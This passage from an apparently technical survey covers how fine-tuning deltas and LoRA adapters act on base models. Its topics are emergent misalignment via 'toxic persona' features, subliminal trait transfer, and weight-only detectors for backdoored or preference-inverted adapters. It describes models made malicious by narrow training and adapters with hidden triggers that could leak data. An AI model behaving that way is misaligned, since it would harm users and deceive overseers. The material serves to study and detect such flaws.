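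None of these descriptions could have come from the adapter file alone, because it contains weights but no activations. The description "responds to Wait" fits a list of several thousand numbers only because the model's activations point in the direction those numbers define when it processes that word.

The study does not establish that the adapter switched on existing circuits. Ward and colleagues tried steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. Vectors had to be more than 50 times the normal size to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait". The model still did better than the base when they switched off the adapter's attention components, but switching off the adapter's MLP components made it do badly on all three benchmarks and worse than the base on one. These experiments show which parts of the adapter matter most, but the removal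 test requires removing a component of the base that the adapter is supposed to use.

### Narrow training that causes broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a surprising side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies that produced it with small adapters.

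Turner and colleagues (2025) still got harmful answers after reducing the update to a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix. This adapter can change the matrix's output along only one direction, so nearly all the content of those answers has to come from what the rest of the network does with that direction.

In the other study, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the model's activations that causes the misaligned behaviour. They took a misaligned model's average activations over misaligned answers and subtracted its average over aligned ones. Adding this vector to the aligned model's activations made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. They also found that different rank-1 adapters within one fine-tune may specialise in different kinds of misalignment.

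So the direction passes the triggering test and, at least in part, the removal test. The presence test is unresolved because the vector came from a fine-tuned model. Adding the vector to the aligned model can produce harmful answers, but that doesn't show that the aligned model ever writes along this direction on its own.

#### Whether the base already has the direction

Wang and colleagues studied this question in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations into a few active features, each with its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, so its features predate the harmful fine-tuning. From its 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

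The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. They suggest that training on bad answers strengthens this persona because a toxic character is more likely to give such answers. The persona also has other habits, so the model becomes malicious in general.

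This is the strongest evidence here that fine-tuning uses circuitry the base model already had. A language model must do much the same computation to predict a villain's next words in a story as to speak like a villain, so the feature plausibly does the same job before and after fine-tuning. The evidence from removing the feature is less direct, because subtracting it can push the activations well past the point where the feature is absent. Wang and colleagues' experiments also concern fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, not Turner and colleagues' rank-1 adapters.

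In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Their rank-32 adapters, trained on subtly harmful advice, made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. They then steered with 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and about a fifth of them caused it. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to talk a model into an "evil" mode, and steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment. Vetter and colleagues appear to have steered models they had already fine-tuned on good advice, so this isn't quite a test of the untouched base.

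A feature that can trigger the behaviour isn't necessarily the one an adapter uses, because the base may have several ways to produce it. Vetter and colleagues subtracted features from misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The features that caused the most misalignment when steered failed to correct it across the three fields of advice. Other features did much better, and one cut the misalignment rate in Gemma 2 to about 1%. The method also can't detect features that form during fine-tuning, so it is bound to favour explanations based on features the base already had.

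Strengthening an old feature may not be enough either. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web documents that activated each feature most strongly. This strengthened 21 of the 23 features they tried, but training on these human-written documents did not reliably produce coherent misaligned answers. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material produced them in up to 10% of answers. This may be because fine-tuning has to connect a persona from pretraining to the role of assistant. If so, emergent misalignment would resemble the backtracking case, in that fine-tuning would add a new connection to an old representation.

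#### Shared attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components involved in three misaligned adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They had trained the adapters separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each adapter, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base and measured how far this moved the base's activations towards a direction associated with misalignment. Of 368 heads, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three adapters.

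They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with the base model's. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical adapter, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers gave averages of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively.

These heads therefore account for much of the behaviour, although the test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each. Haseeb and Tahir removed only what fine-tuning had changed in the heads' outputs, so the heads stayed in place and behaved as they do in the base, where they don't cause misalignment. The result shows where separate adapters act on a shared base, but not whether those heads had the same function before fine-tuning.

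#### How general the effect is

The base model also affects how much misalignment the training causes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, worked with models as small as half a billion weights.

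Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the usual misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. They also found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, so a shared "misalignment direction" may cover several behaviours. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, and found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

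### Learning a feature the base lacks

Some fine-tuning goes beyond what the base can already do. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B needed additional components for entity tracking, and Gröger and colleagues' LoRA made progress on counting vowels even though no linear readout of the base could recover the answer. But in real language models, it is hard to prove that a feature was absent from the base and not just hard to find. Theorists can avoid this problem by choosing exactly what the base contains.

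*When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) models amplification with a network whose neurons already point partly towards the directions the task needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a base in which one of those directions is missing. The network has to learn the function

y = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, wₘ₊₁·x)

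where each w is a feature, a direction in the input that affects the answer. The base has m hidden neurons that match the first m features exactly. It also has a spare neuron, which points in a random direction and has a tiny length α.

The training method adjusts the output weights much faster than the hidden ones. Hidden neurons then turn without changing length, and for a given slope of the loss, their turning speed is inversely proportional to the square of their length. A neuron of length 0.01 therefore turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. As α approaches zero, the spare neuron moves while the old features stay where they are.

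Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability, the spare neuron turns to match the missing feature. The proof requires that the features are at right angles to each other, that m is large enough, and that the number of input dimensions, d, is at least on the order of m². Otherwise the neuron may start where training leads it to a wrong solution. Because the base supplies the old features, the number of training examples needed to learn the new one grows with d but not with m. Learning every feature from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples.

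The training method matters too. In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, ordinary full fine-tuning damaged the old features and did worse on new data. Training only the output weights preserved the old features but could not learn the missing one. Training the two layers at different speeds did both, and so did penalising movement of the hidden weights away from the base.

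By the three tests, the new feature was not in the base. No neuron in the base represented it, and changing the activations could produce it only by supplying it from outside. The feature still passes the removal test, because deleting the spare neuron from the trained network removes the feature.

The finished update is also small in some respects. The change to the hidden layer affects a single neuron, so it has rank 1, and its norm is at most 2α, or 0.02 if α is 0.01. But the neuron's output weight has to reach 1/α, or 100, to make up for the short length of its input weight vector. So a low-rank update with a tiny norm in one layer can be part of teaching a network something new, at least in a two-layer network with random inputs and an idealised base. No comparable theorem exists yet for transformers.

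The effect of such an update still depends on the base. In another network, the same neuron might already be in use, with an input weight vector of length 1 and an output weight of 1. The update would barely change the direction of that vector, but it would add about 100 to the output weight, multiplying the neuron's contribution to the answer roughly a hundredfold.

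## The same delta on a different base

When a developer replaces a base model, people who trained adapters for the old one usually want to keep using those adapters. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heirloom* that Apple changed the language model on its devices at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and that its documentation ties each adapter to one version. Retraining takes time and may need data that nobody kept, so several groups have tried adding an old delta to a new base. Their experiments also measure how much a delta's effect depends on the base.

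Researchers who move a delta to a new base keep the numbers in Δ the same, so they can compare E(θ, Δ; x) with E(θ′, Δ; x). Repeating the training on the new base instead gives them a new delta, fitted to that base. If each delta makes its own model answer in French, this shows that both bases can learn to answer in French, but not what either delta would do on the other base.

### Two versions of Llama

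In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) moved entire fine-tuning deltas between Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the pretrained Llama 3.0 weights from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 weights and added the difference to pretrained Llama 3.1. They also transferred the Llama 3.1 delta to pretrained Llama 3.0. The two pretrained models score within two points of each other on all six benchmarks. The table shows how many points each delta adds to each base's score.

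| Benchmark | 3.0 delta on 3.0 | 3.0 delta on 3.1 | 3.1 delta on 3.1 | 3.1 delta on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | +25.5 | +23.2 | +29.9 | +27.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +11.5 | +10.6 | +31.0 | +27.4 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | +2.7 | +3.7 | +4.6 | +3.3 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | +9.2 | +10.7 | +9.4 | +3.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.8 | −1.7 | +6.1 | +3.3 |
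| IFEval (following instructions) | +42.1 | +46.9 | +44.1 | +42.1 |

The 3.0 delta has nearly the same effect on both bases, including the small loss on MMLU. The 3.1 delta achieves somewhat less on the older base in every row, and much less on GPQA. Even so, a delta's effect on one of these bases predicts most of its scores on the other. The effect of a delta can therefore depend only slightly on the base when the bases are close versions of the same model.

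Lin and colleagues' deltas kept most of their effect when moved between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which casts doubt on Aharon and colleagues' judgement that the effect of a Llama-3 adapter on Llama-3.1 is meaningless. A wrong base name in a configuration file therefore doesn't prove that the adapter will fail.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on three languages and applied those deltas to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the Turkish delta added 12.4 points to Llama 3.0 and 15.5 to Llama 3.1, and the Malagasy delta added 7.7 and 4.7 respectively. The Sinhala delta added 5.7 points to Llama 3.0 but lowered the score of Llama 3.1 by 0.7. Llama 3.1 already scored higher in Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The 0.7-point loss is too small to mean much, but the delta clearly did not improve Llama 3.1's score.

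### Five checkpoints of OLMo 2

To find out when a delta keeps its effect, Lin and colleagues used five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Three come from the main stage of pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The other two come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a shorter second stage on selected data, including scientific and mathematical text. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each delta to each of the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

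| Delta from | Base: 300K | Base: 600K | Base: 929K | Base: second stage, 6K | Base: second stage, 12K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| 300K | 45.1 | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| 600K | 19.0 | 50.7 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| 929K | 14.3 | 25.0 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Second stage, 6K | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Second stage, 12K | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | 75.5 |

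The delta from the 300K checkpoint raises GSM8K accuracy by 32 points on its own base and lowers it by 46 points on the final checkpoint. Both bases are stages of one model's ordinary pretraining. The case against a universal delta-only detector needs one delta and two bases for which the same question has opposite answers, and whether this delta improves GSM8K accuracy is such a question.

A delta can also raise a model's accuracy on one test while lowering it on another. When Lin and colleagues added the 300K delta to the checkpoint at 6,000 steps of the second stage, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 27.5% on GSM8K but rose from 11.6% to 19.2% on MATH500, a set of harder problems.

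Lin and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. One is that stronger bases make better use of a transferred delta. The other is that a delta transfers best between bases that are close together and linearly connected, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. They infer the linear connection from the success or failure of the transfers and do not measure the loss between the bases.

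Linear connection is symmetric, so it can't fully explain why the transfer works in only one direction. The 929K delta adds 4.8 points on the final checkpoint, but the final checkpoint's delta adds nothing on the 929K base. The later delta may mostly elicit mathematical skill that formed in the second stage. The score without any delta jumps from 24.4% to 64.5% by the middle of that stage, so the 929K base may lack the skill that the later delta would elicit.

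Another experiment by Lin and colleagues is consistent with this idea. The delta from OLMo 2 7B's complete post-training raised the IFEval score by 52.6 points both on its own base and on the 929K checkpoint. On a much weaker checkpoint, it raised the IFEval score by 1.1 points and cut the MMLU score from 25.0%, the level of guessing, to 1.4%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model stopped giving answers in a form the scoring could recognise.

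### After further training

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to an adapter as its base keeps changing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage, they added an adapter they had trained for MMLU on the original model.

The adapter did worse on all four later versions than on its own base, but each version still did better with the adapter than without it. Of the four, it did best on the last, which had the most training. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because news is closer to Llama's original pretraining data. The number of training steps is also only a rough guide to distance from the original base, since later training can undo part of an earlier change.

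*ReLoRA* also contains figures that are easy to mistake for a test of rescaling a moved adapter. Accuracy rises from 35.6% to 77.2% on a task of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, and from 52.4% to 73.4% on MMLU. What Xu and colleagues scored was the blend

αP + βΔ

where Δ is the old adapter and P is a low-rank copy of the change from the old base to the new. The lower scores come from α = β = 1, and the higher ones from α = 0.6 and β = 1.9 for the topic task and α = 0.3 and β = 1.8 for MMLU. By the paper's formula, moving the adapter alone would mean adding it to the new base with α = 0 and β = 1, and none of these four scores uses that setting. The 77.2% is also higher than the 76.6% that the full method reaches after more training, which is hard to explain if both are plain test scores. The figures can't tell us how much of a moved adapter's loss comes from having the wrong scale.

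Chen and colleagues trained a personal adapter on Qwen3-4B for each of 19 people, to predict the tag that person would give a film. They then copied the adapters to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same architecture but different weights after further training. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and dropped for 18 of the 19 people. Of the answers the old model had got right, 23% were now wrong.

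The second figure suggests that more answers changed than the average shows. Suppose the old model got 60% of the films right. Losing 23% of those answers would lower accuracy by 13.8 points, so a net loss of 7.2 points would mean that the copied adapter also corrected earlier mistakes, which raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

### Distilled relatives

A distilled model often has fewer layers than the model it imitates, but its weights can stay close enough to the original's for a delta to remain useful. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed an adapter for such moves and tested it mainly on Stable Diffusion image generators. For each adapted matrix W, they allow only changes of the form

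ΔW = USVᵀ

where U and V contain the strongest output and input directions of W, taken from its singular value decomposition, and S is diagonal. Training changes only S, so the adapter can strengthen or weaken directions the base already uses but can't introduce new ones.

To move the adapter, they rebuild ΔW from the source base's directions and project it onto the target's:

ΔW′ = UₜUₜᵀ ΔW VₜVₜᵀ

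Here Uₜ and Vₜ hold the directions of the target's matrix, and the projection discards any part of ΔW outside them. If that matrix is square and has full rank, its directions span the whole space, so the method copies ΔW to the target unchanged.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues also tried copying only S and combining it with the target's own U and V. This scored 0.12 for image quality and match to the prompt, compared with 0.31 for the projected delta. The values in S were the same in both cases, but they produced different deltas because the directions in the target's U and V differ from the source's. Transferring the delta therefore requires the source's directions to rebuild it and the target's directions to project it.

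A second paper, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), extended the projection to ordinary LoRA adapters and compared it with plain copying. Each adapter was trained to make Stable Diffusion XL draw a particular object, then transferred to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from Stable Diffusion XL. On a measure of image similarity, SSD-1B scored 0.352 with no adapter and 0.539 with one trained on it directly. Copying the Stable Diffusion XL adapter into matching layers gave 0.475, and projecting it gave 0.501. Copying thus recovered about two-thirds of the gain from direct training, and projection about four-fifths.

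All these bases belong to the same families. Farhadzadeh and colleagues estimated the difficulty of moving a delta between two models, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing the directions of the models' matrices. Every pair within a family scored below 0.5, and pairs from different families scored higher.

### Separately pretrained bases

Two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining won't necessarily use the same numbered unit for the same function. When Rinaldi and colleagues moved a delta for reading house numbers from one such image model to another, the new base lost 22 points on that task. The delta also damaged unrelated abilities, and accuracy on a separate set of images fell from 68.7% to 52.3%.

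Rinaldi and colleagues' remedy is to reorder the delta before adding it. The procedure matches the units of the two bases as follows.

1. For each pair of attention heads, one from each base, compare the singular values of their query, key and value matrices. Reordering the units inside a head doesn't change these values.
2. Pair up the heads so that the total difference is as small as possible.
3. Within each pair of heads, match the individual units whose weights are most alike. Match the MLP units in the same way.
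4. Apply the resulting reordering to the delta and add it to the new base.

Steps 1 to 3 use only the weights of the two bases, so the reordering can be computed once and reused for every delta moved between them.

Accuracy on a satellite-image task fell by 7.6 points with the delta in its original order but rose by 5.0 after the reordering. An older matching method did worse than no matching, with a loss of 14.1 points. When Rinaldi and colleagues matched everything except the heads, which they left in their stored order, the gain dropped from 5.0 to 2.2 points for the satellite images and from 3.6 to 0.2 for the house numbers.

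Even after reordering, the delta transfers little of the original skill. The fine-tuned source models scored above 95% on both tasks, while the new base started at 49% on satellite images and 46% on house numbers. Adding the reordered delta closed roughly a tenth of that gap at best. Some of the shortfall may come from imperfect matching, which Rinaldi and colleagues think better methods could reduce. Separately pretrained models may also differ in ways that no reordering can undo.

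If the new base has a different architecture, the sum θ′ + Δ may be undefined. Chen and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B and its successor Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers instead of 36. Three out of every four attention layers in the successor are of a new type that lacks the matrices the old adapter modifies.

Reordering and projection both take the weights of the source and target bases as input, so neither method offers a way to read a delta without its base.

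### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on text unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

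Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and found it mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. The student learns its own delta from the teacher's outputs rather than receiving the teacher's delta. There is a gradient argument for why a shared base could matter.

Suppose the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small delta that gives it the trait, and the student starts at θ. By the first-order formula, their outputs on an unrelated input x differ by about J(x)Δ. One step of gradient descent that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

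Δₛ = ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is a positive step size. The dot product of this change with the teacher's delta is

Δ · Δₛ = η‖J(x)Δ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's delta, whatever x is about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, Δ points along the negative gradient of that loss. To first order, the student's step then lowers the same loss or leaves it unchanged.

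In a toy example, the base model has two weights. The gradient of its output on number prompts is (1, 1), and the gradient of its score for "cat" on the question about animals is (1, 0). The teacher's delta is (0.1, 0), which raises both the output and the score by 0.1. To match the teacher on numbers, a student on the same base takes the step 0.05 × (1, 1) = (0.05, 0.05), which also raises its score for "cat" by 0.05.

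Now suppose the student has a different base, which starts with the same outputs but has rates of (−1, 1) on number prompts. To match the same change on numbers, the student takes the step (−0.05, 0.05), which lowers its score for "cat" by 0.05. When the bases differ, the student's step combines the teacher's J with the student's own, so the resulting change can be positive or negative.

The argument still holds if the student's base is a copy of the teacher's with its units reordered. The rates are then reordered too, so gradient descent produces the correctly reordered step and the student still acquires the trait. A delta copied directly between those two bases, however, could fail. The student's base must connect answers about numbers with answers about animals in the same way as the teacher's.

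The argument covers only small steps and gives the direction of the effect, not its size. It also assumes that the teacher's trait comes from a weight delta, but in the experiments Nief and colleagues describe, the trait comes from a prompt. Their results show that a shared base is not enough to produce the effect. The effect was strongest at a LoRA rank of 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It never appeared for dolphins, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also did not appear in Llama 3.1.

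The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one set of rank-32 students on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its standard system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. The students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and in 12.9% with an empty system prompt. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. The adapter had learned to respond to what the base model computes at that word, so a test without the standard prompt would have missed most of the trait.

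### Behaviour vectors in 14 models

The strongest evidence that deltas have a meaning beyond a single base comes from Gröger and colleagues. In each of 14 instruction-tuned models from several families, they trained shift adapters, one for each of 75 behaviours, including languages, output formats and personas. They then asked whether the 75 vectors are arranged the same way in different models.

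The vectors of two models can't be compared directly, because the models use different coordinates and may have residual streams of different widths. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead uses the angles between vectors within each model. It ranks the 2,775 pairs among 75 vectors by angle in each model and measures how well the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated arrangements score around 0.

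The score between models from different families was 0.64. Gröger and colleagues also shuffled the names of the behaviours in one model of each pair, and every pair agreed better before the shuffle than after it. More capable models agreed more with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between capability and agreement. The correlation was only 0.40 on a measure based on which vectors are nearest neighbours, and on a third measure agreement did not rise with capability.

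The same training was repeated on 14 models, and each learned its own vectors. But the result suggests a way to read an unfamiliar vector in a new model. Suppose an auditor has vectors for 74 known behaviours in both an old model and a new one, and finds an unlabelled vector in the new one. The auditor can measure its angles to the new model's 74 known vectors, then look for a behaviour in the old model whose vector has a similar pattern of angles. If the unknown vector is close to the Spanish and Italian vectors and far from the pirate persona vector, it may well be the one for French.

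This works only because the 74 reference vectors come from training on the new model, so they carry information about that base. With a single vector, there are no angles to measure. RSA gives the same result if we rotate all of one model's vectors together, and such a rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length. So even if two models agreed perfectly under RSA, without references we couldn't infer what a single vector means on the new model.

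Even with references, identification could still be unreliable. The score of 0.64 measures agreement across the whole arrangement, and some of that agreement may come from broad groups, with languages close to languages and personas close to personas. That would be enough to recognise an unknown vector as a language, but perhaps not to tell which language. The vector must also affect behaviour when added to the new model. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction had close counterparts in a base model and its distilled version, but steering with it caused backtracking in only one of them.

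### Loss of skill and new behaviour

Nearly all the experiments that move a delta to a different base test whether the intended skill survives. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report benchmark scores. Rinaldi and colleagues add a check on unrelated images, and Chen and colleagues count answers that change from right to wrong. These measurements show that the same delta can help one base and harm another, but they reveal little about which other behaviours appear when a delta is moved.

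For someone screening adapters, a more serious risk than a delta that ruins a model's arithmetic would be one that is harmless on the base where someone checked it but makes another base leak private data or obey a hidden trigger, while its benchmark scores stay normal. Ordinary use would soon expose the arithmetic failure. None of these transfer experiments tested for the hidden kind, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens. To find out, researchers would have to run the same adapters on several bases, include safety questions among the prompts, and compare the answers rather than just the benchmark scores.

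## What detectors that see only the delta can and cannot tell

To build a delta-only detector, developers collect adapters whose history they know, compute numbers from each adapter's weights, and train a classifier to predict the history from those numbers. The argument by premises shows that no such detector can be right about every base. Its accuracy on adapters similar to its training examples has to be measured by experiment, and several groups did this in 2026.

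### From two thin matrices to a score

Most of these detectors work roughly as follows.

1. Multiply the stored factors of each adapted matrix to get BA.
2. Take the singular values of BA, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, which are the strengths of its components.
3. Summarise them in a few statistics.
4. Compare the statistics with those of known clean adapters and combine them into one score.

One common statistic is the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). Another is the largest singular value's share of the total, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ). A third is the spectral entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where each p is one singular value's share of the total. Deltas with singular values (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have norm 4, but the largest share is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, and the entropy rises from 0 to 1.39.

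Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every bad adapter scores below every clean one.

A delta's singular values don't record the directions it reads from and writes to. In Sweeney's experiment with a relabelled Qwen2.5-1.5B, a sentiment adapter worked with the correct sign flips and was almost useless without them. Flipping the signs of rows or columns doesn't change the singular values, so the two deltas have the same norm, share and entropy in every matrix. A detector that uses only these statistics would give both the same score. Holding the base model fixed doesn't solve this, because the detector has discarded information that was in the file.

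### A backdoor detector for three model families

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) based the detector in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule that links a trigger to a fixed response. Such a rule should dominate the update and concentrate its strength in a few singular values. They released the detector in February 2026 and have since revised it, and the results reported in the two versions differ.

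The earlier version used 400 clean and 100 poisoned rank-16 adapters trained for Llama-3.2-3B. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to a rare token and half to a phrase or pattern, with the trigger in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The detector added up the deltas of the four attention matrices at layer 21 and computed five statistics: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the norm, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, it misclassified one clean adapter and two poisoned ones, so its accuracy was 97%.

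The kurtosis and the largest singular value's share made up over 80% of the weight in that classifier's decision, which fits the starting idea. But no matrix can have the values given in the same version's worked example. The largest singular value is 8.5 and its share is 0.92, so the singular values sum to about 9.2. The norm can't exceed that sum, but the example gives a norm of 12.3.

The current version reports 100% accuracy on held-out adapters for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It keeps the four attention matrices separate, which gives 20 numbers per adapter instead of five. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each family, and the most informative statistic differed between families. To use the detector on a new family, a developer first needs labelled clean and poisoned adapters for that family.

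They also compared 2,104 adapters across the three families, using the five statistics averaged over each adapter's matrices. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same family and −0.154 between adapters for different families. Within each pair of families, adapters were still more similar when both were clean or both were poisoned than when only one was poisoned. So poisoning leaves some common trace, but the choice of base model affects the statistics more than poisoning does.

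The 100% result is compatible with the impossibility argument, because each classifier only has to be right about one family. The result also depends on where in the network the adapter makes its changes. On a composite score of adapter separability from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, and they leave open whether it would withstand one who does.

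### Getting rid of the choice of factors

Han and colleagues keep the directions as well as the singular values, so they have to account for different factors that give the same delta. For example, a rank-1 delta can be the product of B = (2, 0) as a column and A = (1, 3) as a row. Multiplying B by −10 and dividing A by −10 gives (−20, 0) and (−0.1, −0.3). Both pairs give the same matrix, with (2, 6) in its top row and zeros below. A classifier that reads A and B directly has to learn from examples that the two pairs are equivalent.

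Their method, W2T (weight-to-token), converts every file to a standard form before any learning takes place. It never writes out the full matrix BA.

1. Split B into Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B have length 1 and are at right angles, and R_B is a small r × r matrix. This is a QR decomposition.
2. Split the transpose of A into Q_A R_A in the same way.
3. Multiply R_B by the transpose of R_A to get an r × r matrix M, and take the singular value decomposition of M.
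4. Multiply the directions found for M by Q_B and Q_A. The results are the output and input directions of BA, and the singular values of M are those of BA.

In the rank-1 example, the lengths of B and A are 2 and √10 in one file, and 20 and √10/10 in the other, so both files give a singular value of 2√10, about 6.32. The output and input directions can still change sign together without changing the product, so W2T fixes a sign convention. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, the paper's formulas give about 525,000 operations instead of 134 million.

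W2T then treats each component as a token and passes the tokens to a transformer, along with the layer and matrix type each came from. For adapters trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it predicted each adapter's accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. The best method that read the raw factors without allowing for the ambiguity had an average error of 0.77 points.

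Predicting what an adapter's training data contained was harder in some cases. The AUC was 0.90 for attributes of faces in adapters for an image generator, 0.74 for attributes of birds, and only 0.61 for emotions in adapters for the language model. An earlier method that builds the same symmetry into its network also scored 0.90 on faces.

The standard form removes an ambiguity within the delta, but not the ambiguity about the base model. In the earlier example of the reordered units, the delta has one standard form but two different effects, depending on which base model it is added to.

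### Adapters trained on inverted preferences

The studies above try to recover an adapter's task, quality or hidden trigger. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether the weights also show that training has made a model more harmful. He made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some of them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. He trained eight adapters on a safety dataset with the two answers swapped, so that training favoured the harmful one, and six on a helpfulness dataset with the same swap. Ten healthy adapters came from ordinary supervised training on the good answers.

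A classifier separated the healthy adapters from the altered ones with an AUC of 1.00, using the norms, singular values and directions in each layer. It also separated adapters with inverted harmlessness from those with inverted helpfulness. This second result is more convincing because the two groups shared their method and settings and differed only in the data, although the test included just five adapters. The directions mattered most, with an average weight in the classifier ten times that of the shape of the spectrum and thirty times that of the norms.

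The separation between healthy and altered adapters may simply reflect the training method. All the healthy adapters came from supervised training and all the DPO adapters had inverted preferences, so a classifier could score perfectly on that comparison by recognising DPO. An adapter trained by DPO on preferences that were not inverted would help to settle this, but none of the study's categories includes such an adapter.

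Paul also built adapters without gradient descent by writing steering vectors into the LoRA matrices. These adapters were broken and produced only incoherent text. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, marked nearly all their output as unsafe, while GPT-4o found no harmful answer among 300. The classifier trained on DPO adapters rated all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Because the steered adapters were broken, this result doesn't establish that the classifier fails to recognise a second route to the same harm, but it does show that a confident score from such a classifier can be meaningless when an adapter came from an unfamiliar method.

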